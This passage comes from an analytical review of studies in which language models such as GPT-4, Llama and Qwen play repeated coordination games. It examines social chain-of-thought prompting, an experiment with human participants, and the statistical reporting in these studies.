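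The pooled rate could also hide the behaviour that GPT-4 showed. A model that always insisted on its favourite in the Battle of the Sexes would match the three fixed opponents in 100%, 0% and 50% of rounds, for an average of 50%. If it also matched half the time in Matching Pennies and always in the other three games, and the games counted equally, its coordination rate would be 0.75, in the middle of Affonso's range. Neither the article nor its supplementary tables give a separate result for the alternating opponent, so the published rates do not show whether newer models, with room to reason, take turns where GPT-4 did not.

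### Letting models exchange messages

*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can settle the Battle of the Sexes by talking, as human couples normally would. Two copies of GPT-4o, or two copies of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, played the game with the same payoffs. In half of the games, each player sent the other a message before every choice.

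The researchers also varied the number of rounds (one or ten), whether the players knew that number, and the language of the prompts (English, Arabic or Vietnamese). They gave each player a cooperative or selfish personality without revealing it to the partner. Ten repetitions of each combination make 1,440 games. The paper reports 1,420, but its count of 15,840 individual decisions fits only 1,440.

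Messages did not help overall. In the ten-round games without them, GPT-4o almost always failed to coordinate at first but improved to a moderate level. With messages, it improved only slightly and coordinated less than it did without them. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly over the rounds without messages and became slightly worse with them. The effect also varied by language. Llama 4 Maverick earned as much or more with messages in Vietnamese, but often did slightly better without them in English and Arabic.

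The evidence that communication does harm is weak, because the confidence intervals are wide and Buscemi and colleagues call the results unstable. The evidence that communication doesn't reliably solve the problem is stronger. The models had plenty of space to make a plan. In ten-round English games of known length, GPT-4o's messages averaged about 500 characters and Llama 4 Maverick's about 685, while "football first, then ballet" takes fewer than 30.

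GPT-4o's almost complete mismatch at the start suggests a systematic clash, since two players who tossed coins would match half the time. Both copies may have insisted on their own favourite, or both may have given way at the same time, like two copies of the alternating opponent. The cause remains unknown because the researchers analysed the length of the messages and their most common words, but not what the players proposed or whether they kept to it.

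## Social chain-of-thought prompting and the experiment with people

When asked, GPT-4 could predict the alternating opponent's next move, but it did not use that knowledge when choosing its own. Akata and colleagues therefore had it predict the opponent's move before choosing, a method they named social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting. They call GPT-4 without this step "base GPT-4".

### How the prompt works

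In each round, GPT-4 received the usual rules and the record of earlier rounds. The researchers then asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so that it could take the prediction into account. The idea came partly from training programmes for autistic children, which include questions about what people might do and what would follow. In the earlier prediction test, the question began "Which option do you predict the other player will choose".

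Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. That reasoning may cover the payoffs, the partner or neither. SCoT specifically asks the model to predict the partner's move. In the Battle of the Sexes, this prediction leaves little else to work out, since the best reply is to make the same move.

The researchers also describe SCoT more broadly, as imagining "the possible actions and their outcomes" before deciding. The broader version requires more of the model, because comparing outcomes already involves working out its best reply. Later studies used the narrower version, in which the model predicts the other player's move and then chooses its own.

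### More matches, mostly by following

These are the rounds, out of ten, in which GPT-4 and its partner matched in the Battle of the Sexes, from the published heat maps:

| Partner | First seat, base | First seat, SCoT | Second seat, base | Second seat, SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses GPT-4's favourite | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Always chooses the other option | 6 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Alternates | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
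| Llama 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Base GPT-4 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

With SCoT, the total number of matched rounds rose from 86 to 143 out of 160. As the first player against the alternating program, GPT-4 chose football, its favourite, in seven rounds and matched the program in eight. The program chose each option five times, so GPT-4 must have matched all five football rounds and three of the ballet rounds. It therefore earned 5 × 10 + 3 × 7 = 71 points, compared with 50 for base GPT-4 and 85 for perfect turn-taking. The program's score rose from 35 to 65. GPT-4 would have had the same result if it had acted on its earlier predictions.

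Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 started alternating in round five. A player that always chose football would also have matched in that round, so the change first showed in round six, when GPT-4 chose ballet.

The article describes only this first-seat game. In the second seat, GPT-4 matched the alternating program three times with SCoT and five times without it. Three matches are worth at most 30 points and five are worth at least 35, so SCoT lowered GPT-4's score. Always picking the same option guarantees five matches with this program, but a player that expects the program to repeat its last move will miss every time. GPT-4 may have made that mistake in some rounds, though the heat maps do not show its predictions.

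SCoT led GPT-4 to follow its partner more than to take turns. When base GPT-4 was the first player and the SCoT version was the second, both chose football in every round, which gave base GPT-4 100 points and the SCoT version 70. When they swapped positions, the SCoT version chose ballet, again its partner's favourite, in nine of the ten rounds. Two copies of the SCoT version both chose football in all ten rounds, so they coordinated perfectly, but the second player never got its favourite. Following still earned more points than failing to match. Against the program that always chose ballet, GPT-4 as the first player earned 63 points with SCoT and 42 without it.

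### The experiment with people

To see how people would fare with base GPT-4 and GPT-4 with SCoT, the researchers recruited 195 participants, on average 27 years old, through the online research platform Prolific. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the two versions. After passing a comprehension test, participants played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers reset the prompt between games, so GPT-4 had no record of the first game when it played the second. Participants received £3 plus a bonus of up to £2 based on their points.

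Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent, and after each game they guessed which it was. Everyone played GPT-4, as the researchers explained afterwards. The team excluded 21 people who failed to choose within 20 seconds in at least one round. The tests on scores have 193 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the 195 participants are those left after the exclusions.

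In the table, β is the estimated effect of SCoT. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none.

| Outcome | β | 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's score, Battle of the Sexes | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 | 80.6 |
| Participant's score, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Both chose the same option, Battle of the Sexes | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 | 13.4 |
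| Both cooperated, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 6.5 |
| Participant guessed "human" | 0.54 | 0.05 to 0.42 (as printed) | 17.6 |

The article describes its regression estimates as standardised, but other units fit the numbers better. The estimates for yes-or-no outcomes look like log-odds, the usual unit for such regressions. If so, the estimate of 0.33 for matching would raise a matching rate of 50% to 58%. A match is worth 8.5 points to a participant on average, so matching in 8 more rounds in every 100 would add about 0.7 points per round, or about 7 points over the whole game. This agrees with the estimate of 0.74 for scores, if that estimate is in points per round. The gain in the Battle of the Sexes is thus moderate, and it is the best-supported result of the experiment.

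In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an effect of 0.24 would raise joint cooperation from 50% to 56%. The evidence for this increase is weaker than its P value of 0.01 suggests. The margin of error is close to what 1,950 independent rounds would give (195 people playing ten rounds each), but rounds within a game are closely related, especially when the partner may stop cooperating for good after one defection. Finding no difference in scores doesn't rule out a small benefit. Replacing mutual defection with mutual cooperation in 6% of rounds would add only about 0.2 points a round, which is well within the interval for the score difference.

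### Did people take GPT-4 for a person?

Participants were more likely to think the SCoT version was human. The estimate for this result is 0.54, but the printed interval is 0.05 to 0.42, which does not contain it. The same interval is printed for joint cooperation, so this one is almost certainly a printing error.

The test statistic printed beside it, *z* = 8.31, also looks wrong. The 195 participants made only 390 guesses, too few for a log-odds of 0.54 to produce a *z* much above 2.7. Counting each guess ten times, once for every round of the game, would give a value near 8.3. The Bayes factor of 17.6 is also far too small for a *z* of 8.31. If each guess counts once, the interval for the log-odds runs from about 0.14 to 0.94. SCoT therefore probably did make GPT-4 seem more human, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

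The guesses also lack a human baseline, because nobody in the experiment played with a person. The experiment can compare how often participants took each version of GPT-4 for human, but not how often they would have guessed "human" for a real person. GPT-4 with SCoT might therefore have passed for a person in this setting, or it might still have been easy to tell apart.

In the press release from Helmholtz Munich, Elif Akata said that "human participants often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI". Some participants did guess wrong, but the experiment only tested how they judged an AI. Showing whether people can tell an AI from a person would also require testing how they judge a person. The participants also had very little information, since they saw only their partner's ten choices between two options in each game.

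Helmholtz Munich presented the findings as groundwork for AI in health care, particularly in mental health, chronic disease and elderly care. Akata gave as examples an AI that encourages a patient to keep taking medication or supports someone through anxiety. The experiment did not involve patients or conversation, and it did not measure health outcomes. Better coordination in a game with known payoffs is weak evidence of how well an AI would do these tasks, where it has to find out what a person wants and can do lasting harm.

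### Reasoning without the social step

SCoT prompting asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move, and it also let the model reason before answering with a single letter. The article reports no condition in which GPT-4 reasoned before choosing without also having to make this prediction, so either change could explain the improvement.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested ordinary reasoning in similar games. They used four models with publicly downloadable weights. Two were Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated each match 10 or 15 times. The models named an action directly, reasoned step by step first, or reasoned in a private scratchpad.

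The researchers measured the distance between how often the players chose each action overall and the nearest Nash equilibrium. A distance of 0 means the two match, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a distance of 2 means both players cooperated in every round.

| Game and mode | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes, direct | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
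| Battle of the Sexes, step by step | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Battle of the Sexes, scratchpad | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, direct | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, step by step | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, scratchpad | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, both kinds of reasoning moved three of the four models further from equilibrium and brought only Qwen 32B closer. When the models answered directly, the pairs that coordinated nearly always settled on the opera, the first player's favourite and the first option listed. When they reasoned, the second player began to stick to its own favourite and coordination declined. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three larger models no longer cooperated in every round once they reasoned. Ordinary reasoning tended to make play more self-interested in both games, whereas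 people coordinated and perhaps cooperated more with GPT-4 when it used SCoT.

This contrast suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, but the two studies differ too much to prove it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos called the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the three larger models no longer cooperated constantly when the researchers changed these names to "Circle" and "Square". Their Prisoner's Dilemma prompt also included a sentence naming mutual defection as the equilibrium. Removing that sentence made little difference to direct answers, but the researchers did not report the same check for models that reasoned, so those models could have picked up the answer from the prompt.

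Their measure is also poorly suited to turn-taking. With the payoffs Akata and colleagues used, two players who alternated perfectly would be 0.18 from the nearest equilibrium, while two who chose at random in the equilibrium proportions would be at distance 0 despite matching less than half the time. A small rise in distance therefore does not necessarily mean that coordination got worse.

### SCoT on newer models

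Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested SCoT itself in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In their inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to the employee's expectations. The researchers ran each version about 50 times and had 67 people play the same game.

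| Model | Average payoff without SCoT | With SCoT | Predictions with SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

On the same scale, people averaged about 27.3. SCoT helped all three models. Sohail and colleagues credit better predictive reasoning, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the models could not predict their opponent. Much of the gain may have come from the models becoming less predictable. Without SCoT, DeepSeek shirked in nearly 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95%, which made them easy to exploit. With SCoT, they changed their choice in 39% and 70% of rounds, respectively.

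In rock-paper-scissors, DeepSeek scored about the same overall with and without social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting. With SCoT, its scores fell less steeply as opponents became more sophisticated, so it must have scored lower against simpler opponents and higher against more sophisticated ones, by roughly the same amount.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives a theoretical result about players who predict the other player's next move and give the best reply to it. Under certain conditions, these players eventually settle close to an equilibrium of the single round, but they cannot in general sustain cooperation that depends on rewards in later rounds. In the Battle of the Sexes, a single-round equilibrium can mean choosing football every time, as the two copies of GPT-4 with SCoT did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it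 means mutual defection. If SCoT did increase cooperation between GPT-4 and people, GPT-4 was not simply giving the best reply to its prediction, and may have cooperated when it expected cooperation.

Kang reports that simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B confirmed the theory. Two copies of the model played at least 200 rounds, 20 times for each game and method. Qwen 3.5-27B normally reasons before it answers, but Kang turned this off in the base condition and kept it off when adding SCoT. Sohail and colleagues did not try SCoT on GPT-5 because it already reasons by default. Without the prompt, GPT-5 scored about as well as people in the inspection game and better than people in rock-paper-scissors. So neither study measured whether SCoT adds anything when a model is already free to reason, as most leading models now are.
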